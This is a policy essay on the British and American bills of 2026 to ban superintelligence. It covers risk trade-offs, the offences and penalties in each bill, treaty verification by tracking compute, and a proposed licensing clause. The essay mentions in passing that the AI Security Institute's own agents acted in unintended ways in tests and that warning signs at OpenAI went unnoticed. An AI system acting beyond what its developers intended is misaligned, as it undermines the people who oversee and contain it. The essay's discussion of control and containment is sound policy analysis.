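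This is a good objection to the slogan "better safe than sorry", but a much weaker one to an argument that compares the two risks, as the break-even calculation does. Someone who thinks waiting is more dangerous can use a larger *d*. With the other figures unchanged, though, *d* would have to be about 9% to bring the break-even wait down to one year. Humanity would then lose nearly a tenth of everything superintelligence could offer for each year it waited, and it is hard to think of a pandemic or war likely enough to justify that figure.

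Precaution can kill people. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, Germany closed many of its nuclear reactors early and burned more coal instead. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The Germans had let a vivid danger distract them from a familiar one, and supporters of a ban on superintelligence could make the same mistake. But the German case differs because engineers knew enough about reactors and coal smoke for people to compare the risks, and because a reactor accident could not have killed everybody.

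Another common complaint is that precautionary reasoning would have stopped every important invention, because somebody can always imagine a disaster. Hinton's condition would not stop an invention on those grounds if scientists could explain why the disaster wouldn't happen. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, would have met it. In 2008 opponents went to court to stop physicists from switching the collider on, claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But for billions of years cosmic rays have been striking the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, and the Earth is still here. Nearly all physicists accepted this argument before the machine started. There is no comparable evidence from nature that superintelligence would be safe.

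Stephen Gardiner, borrowing from John Rawls, suggested in 2006 that it is rational to focus on the worst outcome instead of averaging over all outcomes under three conditions: people can't assign reliable probabilities, some of the possible outcomes are unacceptable, and people care relatively little about what they might gain above the level that caution guarantees. Superintelligence clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is doubtful. A healthy 30-year-old may care little about the difference between a good life and an astonishing one, but a patient with motor neurone disease cares a great deal about what superintelligence might offer. Gardiner's principle therefore supports Hinton's argument for many people but not for everyone, so an argument for waiting still has to compare the harms of waiting with the harms of going ahead.

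Finally, a pause might leave people in more danger when it ended. Bostrom lists this among more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while the law held AI back, and AI would then advance suddenly when the law was lifted, before anybody had time to get used to the stages in between. In the break-even calculation, this would raise *q*, the risk after consensus. If that risk were 5% instead of 1%, the break-even wait would fall from 9.5 years to 5.4, so a pause that didn't cover chips would be worth less than one that did.

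Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause would become permanent by habit, because there would always be a respectable reason to wait another year. He compares those in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but finds the water too cold every day. This is a real risk, but people can correct it for as long as they remain in charge. A later generation could still build a superintelligence if it thought its parents had been too timid, but it could not undo their decision if they had built one that nobody could control.

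## What the proposed bans would do while the condition is unmet

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills that would make building superintelligence a serious crime. Hinton backed the British bill because scientists have not reached a consensus on safety, but ControlAI's draft of it has no provision for ending the ban if they do. The American ban is explicitly permanent.

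### The offences in the British Bill

Published accounts of the Bill that Alex Sobel presented on 8 September match the draft that ControlAI wrote in May. Pinsent Masons quotes a definition of superintelligence that differs from the draft's by one word, and describes the same monitoring, criminal offences and duty to seek a treaty. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) quotes the same prohibition on "development, deployment and operation". Neither account mentions a clause that would end the ban. MPs often present such bills with little more than a title and publish the full text later, so the draft is the best guide to the details.

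ControlAI's draft would make it an offence to try to develop a superintelligence or to help someone else do so. Recklessness would also be an offence. A developer would be reckless if its work carried a substantial risk of leading to a superintelligence and it ignored that risk, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

Suppose a London company trains a model to find and repair flaws in banks' software, and the model also becomes much better at hacking banks. Hacking is one of the draft's precursor skills, so a court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk. The company could still argue that a reasonable developer would have done the same, but this would be much harder if it had ignored the precautions that the Home Secretary must prescribe, such as filtering hacking material out of the training data.

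A developer's ability to control the finished system would make almost no difference in court. A court judging recklessness would have to consider any extra precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not precautions for managing one afterwards. A developer with an excellent control method could still be guilty, and the method would help it only at sentencing, if at all.

A separate offence would cover automated AI research, because AI systems that build their own successors could bring superintelligence much closer. Developers would break the law if they intentionally let AI systems do a substantial part of the research without a person approving the methods before each important stage. This would affect work already under way. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the Prime Minister reads from a letter where the AI Security Institute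 told him that companies are now using AI to build their next models. Companies could comply by having an engineer approve every stage, though a busy engineer might approve everything.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the draft also puts duties on the businesses that supply computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers, which would have to keep a register of how much computing power each customer received and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Every supplier would have to report any suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test its models without letting the developer watch. In an emergency the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule.

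An individual who developed a superintelligence, or automated AI research, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was greater, the same limits as in Britain's Online Safety Act. For a company with a turnover of £36.5 billion, the maximum would be £3.65 billion. A court could add up to £5 million for each further day the offence continued, and would normally have to order the model destroyed.

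The draft would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban. The government would have to convene or co-host a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months and report to Parliament on its progress every year.

### A permanent ban for a temporary reason

Ministers could not lift the ban themselves. The draft lets them add to the list of precursor skills and forbidden research aims, but requires them to include automated AI research and the four skills already named.

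The draft defines the banned systems by what they can do, so it would cover a system that could overpower the police but reliably obeyed people. Building such a system would be a crime even if scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. A defender of the draft could say that the definition provides a way out by leaving out harmless systems, such as the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio hopes to build. But the draft does not let a developer ask for a ruling in advance, so the developer might have to wait for a jury to decide which kind of system it had built.

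The law Hinton supported is stricter than the reason he gave for it requires. But until scientists reach a consensus on safety, bans with and without an end condition forbid the same things, so someone who wants the conditional ban can sensibly support the unconditional one if nothing better is available.

Parliament could repeal the law once there was a consensus, since no British Parliament can bind a later one. There is a decent case for relying on repeal instead of writing the condition into the law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. A vote in Parliament is also a rough measure of the public buy-in that the Statement on Superintelligence requires. And without a condition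 in the law, companies would have no reason to lobby scientists to declare it met.

A government with the power to repeal a ban can use it whether or not the evidence supports doing so. In 2019 the British government imposed a moratorium on fracking for shale gas in England, to last until new evidence showed that companies could do it safely. A new government lifted the moratorium in September 2022. On the same day, the British Geological Survey published a review which found that forecasting the earthquakes caused by fracking was still a scientific challenge. The next prime minister restored the moratorium about five weeks later.

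The opposite happened with whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to pause commercial whaling and promised to reconsider the pause by 1990, using the best scientific advice. In the early 1990s its scientific committee unanimously recommended a cautious method for setting catch limits, but the pause remains in force, largely because many member countries had come to oppose all whaling. Parliament could make either mistake with a ban on superintelligence.

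The worldwide ban that the draft directs the government to seek also has no end condition, and a treaty imposing it would make repeal even harder. Parliament could still repeal its own law after Britain joined, but Britain would be breaking the treaty unless it withdrew or persuaded the other members to change the terms.

### The American bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the act would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about twice that for GPT-4, released in 2023, so the pause would stop essentially every new frontier model.

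The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Nobody can say how long the staffing and rulemaking would take. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. Senators could lengthen the pause by holding up appointments in the same way, and a president could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules.

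| | British draft | American bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Banned, with no clause for ending the ban | Banned permanently |
| Other advanced AI | Precautions against improving dangerous skills, and no automated AI research | A pause until a new department has staff and rules, then charters |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | £18 million or 10% of turnover, plus daily fines | A "corporate death penalty" |
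| Role of scientific advice | Ministers must consider the best evidence when they set precautions | An expert board advises the department |
| Other countries | A duty to seek a treaty | A policy of seeking agreements, supported by export controls |

Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentences they propose to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their proposed department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

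The lawmakers propose a permanent ban for reasons that might not always apply. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Sanders says he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar wants to ban those "too powerful to control". If scientists learned to control a superintelligence, neither reason would apply to it. The announcement also presents the bill as holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their promises to stop. But the companies promised to stop if they lacked adequate safeguards, whereas the ban would continue however good the safeguards became.

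Sanders also objects that a handful of wealthy owners should not decide humanity's future. That objection could still apply after a scientific consensus on safety. It would support a rule about who may build superintelligence and who must consent, but the bill's summary contains no such rule.

### What happened to the bills

The day before Sobel presented his Bill, the minister for AI explained the British government's approach in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He told MPs that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. He also announced money for defences against AI-assisted attacks and promised to consider stronger guidance. This is a reasonable response to those incidents, but it leaves open whether the same precautions would contain a far more capable system.

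On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the Bill. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a "coalition of the willing" behind a treaty, as Stan reported. The government still refused to support the Bill. According to Figueiredo, it said that a ban was not the "right approach" but that it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. Later that month Narayan (2026) told the chair of the MPs' committee in a letter that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go.

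The Bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. MPs probably never reached it, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate six days later as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

By the end of November, Burnham sounded much closer to its supporters. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and a plan for G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Burnham was particularly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, which the draft's offence of automated research is meant to prevent. He wanted developers to disclose risks and let independent experts check their work, but he did not propose a ban.

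Burnham's own advisers also support Hinton's factual claim. According to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. The institute told Burnham it was "highly uncertain", but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A government can accept all this and still reject Sobel's Bill, but it then needs another way to ensure that nobody builds a system people cannot control. Rough's briefing for MPs, *AI safety* (2026), points out that Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although Labour promised binding regulation in 2024.

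The American bill has had a similar reception. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists staff at leading AI companies among the bill's supporters but describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. If Congress has not passed the bill by early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

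Even a much milder proposal failed that September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that the Republican senator John Kennedy had sought unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act. A single objection defeats such a request, so we can infer little from the failure about how many senators agreed with him.

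### Hinton's other advice that autumn

Hinton also gave advice that sounds much less drastic than a ban. He compared regulation to a steering wheel rather than brakes, and he wanted AI models tested like new medicines. On 13 October he, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published an open letter asking for an international body to oversee the containment of AI models that can hack. Constantin reported that the body would set standards for containment and record failures.

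The comparison with medicines fits a conditional ban very well. Nobody may sell a new medicine in Britain until the regulator has approved it, and a company can apply whenever it has the evidence. The British draft would fit Hinton's views better if it similarly let companies apply for approval, and required that approval before training.

A ban on superintelligence alone would also steer AI development, since developers could still work on medical AI or better translation. The American pause would be much more like a brake, because it would stop new frontier models whatever their purpose. Hinton spoke at a briefing for senators that Sanders organised, but that does not mean he supports every part of Sanders's bill.

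The containment letter mostly concerns systems that already exist. It fits the British draft less well, because containment standards would be most useful if developers kept building models that can hack, while the draft would require precautions against improving that skill. But a country with a ban would still need to contain its existing models, and other countries would keep making new ones. The record of failures would also give scientists better evidence about which control methods work. OpenAI's long delay in telling the Australian government about a breach shows that voluntary reporting is too slow.

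### Vague offences and useful research

Life imprisonment is a harsh penalty for an offence that nobody can define precisely. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the House of Lords heard in January that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can build it. Criminal law often relies on loose standards such as recklessness, but juries have no experience of reckless AI development to draw on, as they do with reckless driving.

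The draft reduces this problem by requiring official precautions that developers can follow and a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution. It could go further by letting developers ask for a binding ruling before training, as British companies can ask the tax authorities to clear some transactions. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, the ban on building it will do almost no harm, but the restrictions on precursor skills would still do a lot, since they apply to models companies can build today.

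Those restrictions could also obstruct safety research. An AI that designed its own alignment experiments, as Joe Carlsmith hopes some will, would probably be doing what the draft calls automated AI research. The offence covers designing the rewards and feedback used in training, with no exception for safety. A laboratory could therefore break the law by using AI to look for the method of control that scientists are waiting for. The ban also binds the government, so the AI Security Institute would have to be careful too.

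The draft requires the Home Secretary to show Parliament that the precautions restrict no more than the threats justify, but this requirement does not cover the offence of automated research. An exemption for all safety research would be too broad, because a company could describe almost any improvement to its models as safety work. A better compromise would be to license named projects that are open to inspectors and limited to models below a stated level of capability.

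### Builders abroad

A British ban would directly stop very few projects. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that the most advanced models mostly come from companies headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. The draft covers work if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. That would include a training project run by Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move it to California. If it did, Britain would lose skilled people and tax revenue without making the world any safer.

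Sobel sensibly answers in PoliticsHome that his Bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, but would force the government to confront the threat. He expects Britain's influence to come from its history of hosting AI summits and its presidency of the G20. A peer had raised the same idea in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, urging the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). A government that had banned superintelligence at home would at least be asking other countries to accept a rule it had already accepted itself.

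Ministers have so far preferred international cooperation that is less demanding than a ban. Lord Leong listed Britain's work with the G7, G20 and United Nations on international safety standards (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). Lord Goldsmith asked in September about talks on regulating superintelligence, and the reply described sharing information on capabilities and risks (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Sharing information about risks is useful, but it does not oblige any country to stop building superintelligence.

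China is a bigger problem for the American bill than for the British one, because the United States has most of the leading companies. A permanent American ban would take effect whether or not China agreed. Sobel argues that no country would benefit from building an uncontrollable system first, because it would endanger that country as much as everyone else. But this argument deters only a government that believes it. A Chinese official who shared Yann LeCun's view that developers will build AI to be obedient would see an American ban as an advantage for China.

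For that reason, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led jointly by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and ban research leading towards superintelligence, and each could check that the others complied. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will does not yet exist.

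### Checking that others comply

A treaty without inspections can make its honest members less safe. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

Large training runs are easier to find than germs because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations, the figure in the American bill, would take about 800 chips running for a year, or about 9,500 running for a month. A cluster of 9,500 such chips needs more than ten megawatts of electricity. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so inspectors could also follow each large shipment from the factory to its data centre. They would then have to establish whether the chips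 were training a new model or answering users' questions, which would probably take monitoring equipment or regular access.

Enforcing a limit on computing power gets harder as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given model fell by two-thirds every year, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and about 40 chips could do in a month what once took 9,500. A government could hide 40 chips in an office basement. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, or the treaty would have to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research as well, but it is much harder to detect because ideas don't take up space or use electricity.

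Imperfect inspections might still deter a government that feared sanctions. If a secret project took three years and inspectors had a 30% chance of discovering it each year, they would catch it about two-thirds of the time (1 − 0.7³ = 0.66). Those odds would be less reassuring to everyone else if a project the inspectors missed could end in a loss of control.

### A clause for lifting the ban

Drafters could connect the British ban to Hinton's condition by adding a clause like this one:

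1. Nobody may develop a superintelligence without a licence. A licence covers one developer, one method and a stated amount of computing power.
2. Ministers may propose a licence only after a panel of 25 scientists has certified that the developer can build the system safely and keep it under control. At least 23 of them must agree.
3. The science academies of several countries choose the panel. Nobody may serve who has worked for an AI company, or owned shares in one, during the previous five years.
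4. The panel must see all the evidence, including a safety case and the results of tests that outsiders designed and ran on at least three successive generations of weaker models.
5. The panel publishes its reasons, and its certificate takes effect a year later unless the panel withdraws it in response to criticism.
6. Both Houses of Parliament must then approve the licence.
7. Inspectors work inside the laboratory and can stop the project if the developer departs from the method.
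8. The panel reports every year on what evidence is still missing. The ban continues until Parliament approves a licence.

The panel would judge the science, and Parliament would decide whether the public should accept the remaining risk. Three stubborn scientists could block a good method for years. Excluding company employees would also leave out many of the people who know frontier models best, so employees should give evidence without voting, as drug companies' scientists do. The AI Security Institute would be a more experienced judge than a new panel, but it belongs to a government that wants Britain to profit from AI, and in tests in 2026 its own agents acted in ways it had not intended.

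A method could pass all the required tests on three generations of weaker models and still fail on the next, so the results could mislead the panel. The safety case would need to include a good explanation of why the results should carry over, and the panel would have to reject it otherwise. Letting 25 people see everything would also increase the chance of a leak, which could help a less careful developer. A rival abroad might overtake the licensed project during the year of public criticism, and ministers would then be under pressure to shorten the wait.

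Parliament might approve a licence because the economy was weak, or refuse one because the subject had become unpopular. It could also delete the whole clause by a simple majority, so the clause would mainly make ignoring the scientists embarrassing. The inspectors are meant to deal with the risk that a developer won't follow a method that can be safe. They would need to notice within hours the kind of warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed for weeks.

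People in other countries would share the risk of a British superintelligence but have no vote on the licence. A treaty with the same clause would give their governments a say, but the members would first have to agree on who would choose the panel. China and the United States would each suspect the other's scientists of following government orders. A government whose companies were close to building superintelligence could still leave the treaty, unless the other members had set severe penalties for leaving.
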